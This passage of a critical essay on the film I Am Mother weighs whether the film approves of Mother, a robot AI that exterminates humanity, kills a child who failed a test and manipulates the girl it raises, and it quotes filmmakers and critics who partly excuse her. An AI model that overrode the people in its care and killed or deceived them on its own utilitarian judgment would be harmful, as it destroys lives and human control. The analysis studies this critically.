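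The researchers also used a language model to sort the reasons for bad decisions in 783 of the works. The most common were misinterpreting directives (14.8 percent) and utilitarian calculation (14.6 percent), both of which critics have offered as explanations of Mother. The researchers warn that the model's recall of the stories is unreliable. In its account of *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet launches a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet, a motive much closer to Mother's. In the film, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

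## Whether the film approves of Mother's plan

Commentators disagree about whether Sputore and Green tell the story so that viewers come away thinking Mother was right. Some defend her as well-meaning, some see an abuser whose victim carries on her work, and others think the film leaves the verdict to its audience. The answer depends largely on the last few minutes, when Daughter takes charge of the embryos. Mother's plan looks better if Daughter chose this freely than if Mother steered her into it.

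### What the makers say in Mother's defence

Sean Lahiff, the film's editor, told Francisco that Mother's intentions were "ultimately for the good of humankind as she saw it". Francisco called this a radical take, but it is fairly modest, because the words "as she saw it" describe what Mother believed without saying that she was right.

Sputore's defence is also about Mother's motives. He told Reed that she loves humanity and sees its relationship with machines as "symbiotic". In the interview that Cinenus reposted, he said she wanted "what was best for the humans in her charge". That phrase leaves out nearly everyone she killed, and it doesn't fit her treatment of the child who failed the exam, who was in her charge.

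Reed replied that perhaps Mother loves humanity "a little too much", and added that they should avoid spoilers. Sputore said "that's right", but he may have been agreeing only about the spoilers. "Too much" is generous to Mother, because she would not have carried out her plan if she had loved the people already alive a little more.

Neither man defends the extinction, and Sputore mostly asks questions when he talks about right and wrong. In Bloody Disgusting's *'I Am Mother' Robot is Almost Entirely Practical, Director Grant Sputore Reveals*, he said people now disagree about "what is right to begin with" as well as how to do it. He also said that technology "isn't to be feared", but that a smartphone is very different from an AI that makes its own decisions.

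Andy Nelson of TruStory FM comes closer to excusing what Mother did. He told his co-host, Pete Wright, that she isn't evil because she is following her programming, and that perhaps she lacked the right guardrails. When Wright asked whether the humans were to blame for their own deaths, Nelson said they were, "a hundred percent". He shifts the blame from Mother to her makers, but that doesn't make the plan any better. He also assumes that she is doing what her programming requires, which the film never establishes.

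Another defence of Mother's plan is Robertson's point that Woman's behaviour justifies Mother's worries about humanity. But Sputore told Wixson that neither Woman nor Daughter can be blamed for acting as her conditions require. He said that Woman represents "the primal human animal", which does what it must to survive, while Daughter has had the benefit of comfort. If he is right, Mother could have improved the old humanity by improving its conditions.

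### The case against her

Seitz thought the ending was the best thing in the film, and he read it as bleak. He called it an unusually realistic view of how cycles of abuse repeat through history. He saw *I Am Mother* as a Frankenstein story in which the monster has become a creator, breeding humans in what he called "a eugenics operation". He took the final close-up to mean that Daughter is now much like Mother.

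Seitz accepted Mother's feelings as real, but he thought she was closer to the mother in *Mommie Dearest*, a film about the actress Joan Crawford's cruelty to her daughter, than to cinema's kinder parents. On this view, Mother's intentions don't excuse her even if Lahiff is right about them, because abusive parents often believe they are acting for the child's good.

Will Sikich, reviewing the film for *Off Kilter*, also read it as a story about abuse. He thought both older figures fail Daughter, since Woman deceives her almost as soon as Daughter stops trusting Mother. In his view, the film's central truth is that nothing shapes a person's identity like a mother's love and abuse.

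Mother's killing of an earlier girl is the hardest thing for her defenders to justify. In Green's shooting script, Mother calms Daughter's nerves by telling her that the exam is "more a test of my competence than yours". If the exam measures how well Mother teaches, the earlier girl died because Mother had taught her badly. The Cinemaholic asks what moral code could allow anyone to kill a child over "a stupid test".

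In *Sci-Fi Film Fest*, Walsh (2019) discussed the film with Sam Blair, a hospice chaplain, for a Christian academic network. Walsh called the idea of disposable training humans "brutal and inhumane". Blair recognised himself in Mother when she tries one song after another to quiet the baby, and he thought parents and Mother both learn from their mistakes. But he said parents and children have to live with those mistakes, whereas Mother just starts over.

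Blair compared the plan to the flood in Genesis, in which God destroys a wicked humanity and begins again, and admitted that this raises an awkward question for believers. He thought the flood story was more about God's wish to preserve people than to destroy them. That is harder to say of Mother. God spared Noah, a good man, and his family, but The Cinemaholic points out that some of the people Mother killed must have met her ethical standard too, and asks why she didn't keep them to help raise the children.

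Mother's treatment of Woman shows a further inconsistency. According to Refinery29, Mother gets rid of Woman because Woman is a failed experiment who keeps choosing her own survival over other people. Blair, however, didn't consider Woman a bad person for the same conduct. He had seen grief make people do desperate things, and he thought she wanted company so badly that she lied to herself as well as to Daughter.

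Refinery29's second article on the ending, *How Daughter & Woman Are Connected In Netflix's I Am Mother*, counts Daughter's willingness to let a stranger into the bunker among the reasons Mother judged her worthy. If so, Mother wants people to be kinder than she is willing to be, since she approves of Daughter for helping a wounded woman and then goes out and kills that woman.

### Leaving the verdict to viewers

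Sputore told Pearson that he likes films that don't tie everything up "neatly with a bow", so that people go away and form theories. He told Lines that he did not find the ending very ambiguous, but he was talking only about Daughter's growing up. He didn't say what she concludes about the plan, and her actions could suggest either approval or disapproval, since she shoots the robot that carried it out and then takes over the work.

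Commentators who call the ending open often mean only that they don't know what happens next. Sikich leaves it to the viewer's imagination whether Daughter will rise above "Mother's twisted purpose", but he judges that purpose by calling it twisted. Wright and Nelson treated the plan's merit as more of an open question. Wright asked whether the result might be worth the harm, which Nelson called an interesting question but didn't answer directly. Later, while they were discussing how soon the new humans would rediscover sex, Wright observed that Brother would one day be thirteen. Nelson then said he doubted the plan could fix anything for good, because "humans will end up being humans again".

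Some of the openness may be a side effect of how Sputore and Green arranged the story. The A.V. Club's reviewer complained that so many disturbing revelations arrive in the last half hour that viewers have little time to feel anything about them. Viewers also have little time to think about them. Mother explains the extinction in a few lines, while robots are breaking in and Daughter is holding a baby. Nobody in the scene can argue with her at length, so viewers have to work out the objections themselves after the film.

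### The theory that Woman was Mother's first child

Many viewers believe that Woman was the first child Mother raised. This affects how they judge the plan, because it would make Woman one of Mother's subjects rather than a survivor of the old humanity.

The theory begins with the date on screen, day 13,867, which is almost 38 years after the extinction. Green's script describes Daughter as nearly 17, and Sputore told Reed she was 18, so Mother must have brought her to term about 20 years after the film's opening scene. The baby in that scene would now be about Woman's age.

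The numbering of the children supports the same reading. The Cinemaholic noticed that the first embryo is numbered one and that a three appears on Daughter's exam results. Daughter finds traces only of the second girl, which leaves the first unaccounted for. Woman could be that first child, since she is an orphan whom survivors took in, and Mother's parting questions to her touch on where she came from.

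None of this proves the connection. The date shows only that somebody came before Daughter. Mother could have killed the first child as well, and could have spared an orphan from the mines because she expected to have a use for her. In *We Tried to Guess the Twist in I Am Mother*, Surette accurately describes the connection as "heavily implied but never absolutely confirmed".

Looper takes the film's dogs to stand for Woman, whom Mother keeps alive because she is useful. Woman asks whether Daughter sees her as a pet. Daughter then watches a nature documentary about half-wild dogs that "are no pets" but that people in the Arctic couldn't do without, and she later leaves Woman an origami dog. This reading fits the ending well, but Mother could have found Woman useful without having created her.

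In a stronger version of the theory, Woman and Daughter are clones. Refinery29 thinks this likely because they look alike. Heaven of Horror states it as fact and says that a picture of the second girl looks exactly like Daughter. If they are clones, Mother has run something close to a controlled experiment, raising one girl in safety and leaving a genetically identical one among desperate people. The difference between the two adults would then be due to how they lived. This would weaken Mother's case, because Woman would have no inborn fault that a better humanity could be free of.

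Seitz asks why Mother tortures Woman to find the other survivors if she has been managing Woman's life all along, and this is the main difficulty for the theory. Mother also hides a tracking device in Woman's bag and follows it to the shipping container, which she would hardly need to do if she already knew where Woman lived. The Cinemaholic supposes that Mother did know, and that her robots drove Woman to the bunker with a carefully placed shot.

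A looser version of the theory avoids both problems. Mother could have let the first child go and told her robots not to harm the child, without watching where she went. Woman's arrival at the bunker would then be luck that Mother used for her own purposes. This explains the torture and the tracker, and it still fits what Mother says to Woman at the shipping container. But it means that Mother planned less of Daughter's story than she does in many explanations of the ending.

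Sputore and Green have not settled the matter in interviews. Sputore avoided Reed's question about the resemblance between Swank and Rugaard, but said there was "a very interesting line of conversation to be had there". The remark suggests that he had an answer, but it doesn't confirm the theory. When Lines asked what had made Swank right for the part, Sputore talked about her toughness in *Million Dollar Baby* and didn't mention a likeness. He and Green later recorded a commentary with the filmmaker Roseanne Liang for Sputore's podcast, The Commentary Cast. The description of the episode, *I AM MOTHER // GRANT SPUTORE*, calls Woman "an inexplicable stranger" and doesn't mention where she came from.

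### Whether Daughter is free

Sputore told Lines that by the end Daughter is "completely independent of everyone around her". Looper's writer holds almost the opposite view: "She feels independent, but she's not." Looper argues that Daughter completes Mother's plan to create a better human race by replacing her, and that the ending is far less empowering than it feels to Daughter. Surette agrees that Daughter does exactly what Mother wanted.

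Much of the plot supports Looper's reading. Mother controlled what Daughter knew for most of her life, and may have arranged the visit that made Daughter doubt her. Daughter also had nobody else to consult. Sputore told Pearson that in the first draft she had a brother to confide in from the beginning, and that he and Green removed the brother to leave her stuck between Mother and Woman. Blair thought that children can understand their own principles only if they encounter other people's as they grow up, and Daughter had encountered only Mother's.

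Daughter's options are also poor. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to I Am Mother* points out that leaving the bunker would mean abandoning thousands of embryos she thinks of as brothers and sisters. Outside there is a burned landscape and one person who has lied to her. Anyone who cared about other people would probably go back, and Mother raised Daughter to care about others.

Daughter could have chosen the outcome even though Mother wanted it. Most parents hope their children will turn out kind, and we don't usually think a kind adult is less free because her parents wanted her to be kind. Pajiba's review describes the story in roughly this way, as one about a parent, "even a robot one", who eventually has to stand back and let the child go.

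In a 1969 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who secretly wants a man to do a certain thing and will force him if he seems about to decide against it. The man decides to do it for his own reasons, so nobody interferes. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible for his action even though he could not have avoided it. By the same reasoning, Daughter's decision to go back for her brother can be her own even if Mother would never have allowed anything else.

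The comparison is imperfect because the man in Frankfurt's example formed his reasons without help, while Mother spent 17 years shaping Daughter's. But everyone gets their reasons from somewhere, and there is good evidence that Daughter's are no longer just Mother's. Surette thinks Mother wanted someone who puts the species first, but Daughter crosses a wasteland for the sake of one baby, and when she returns she attacks Mother for killing the children who didn't measure up. Daughter takes the value of human life more seriously than Mother, who taught it to her. Blair thought this value was what Daughter kept from her upbringing after rethinking everything else.

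The best argument that the film condemns Mother's plan is that Daughter is appalled by the killings. If Mother succeeded in raising a morally better person, that person's opinion of the killings ought to count. A defender of Mother can answer that Daughter would not exist without the plan, but people can condemn a crime even if they owe their existence to it.

Daughter's judgement is therefore more independent than Looper allows, but Mother still has power over her. When Daughter asks to raise the children herself, robots are cutting through the door, and she knows what Mother did to a girl who disappointed her. Sputore is right that Daughter has learned to make her own moral judgements, but he goes too far in calling her independent of everyone, since she is asking permission from someone who could kill her.

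Seitz and The Cinemaholic both imagined that Daughter might raise a generation able to fight the robots. Mother would presumably try to prevent that, but the film ends before Daughter, once in charge, does anything Mother would want to stop.
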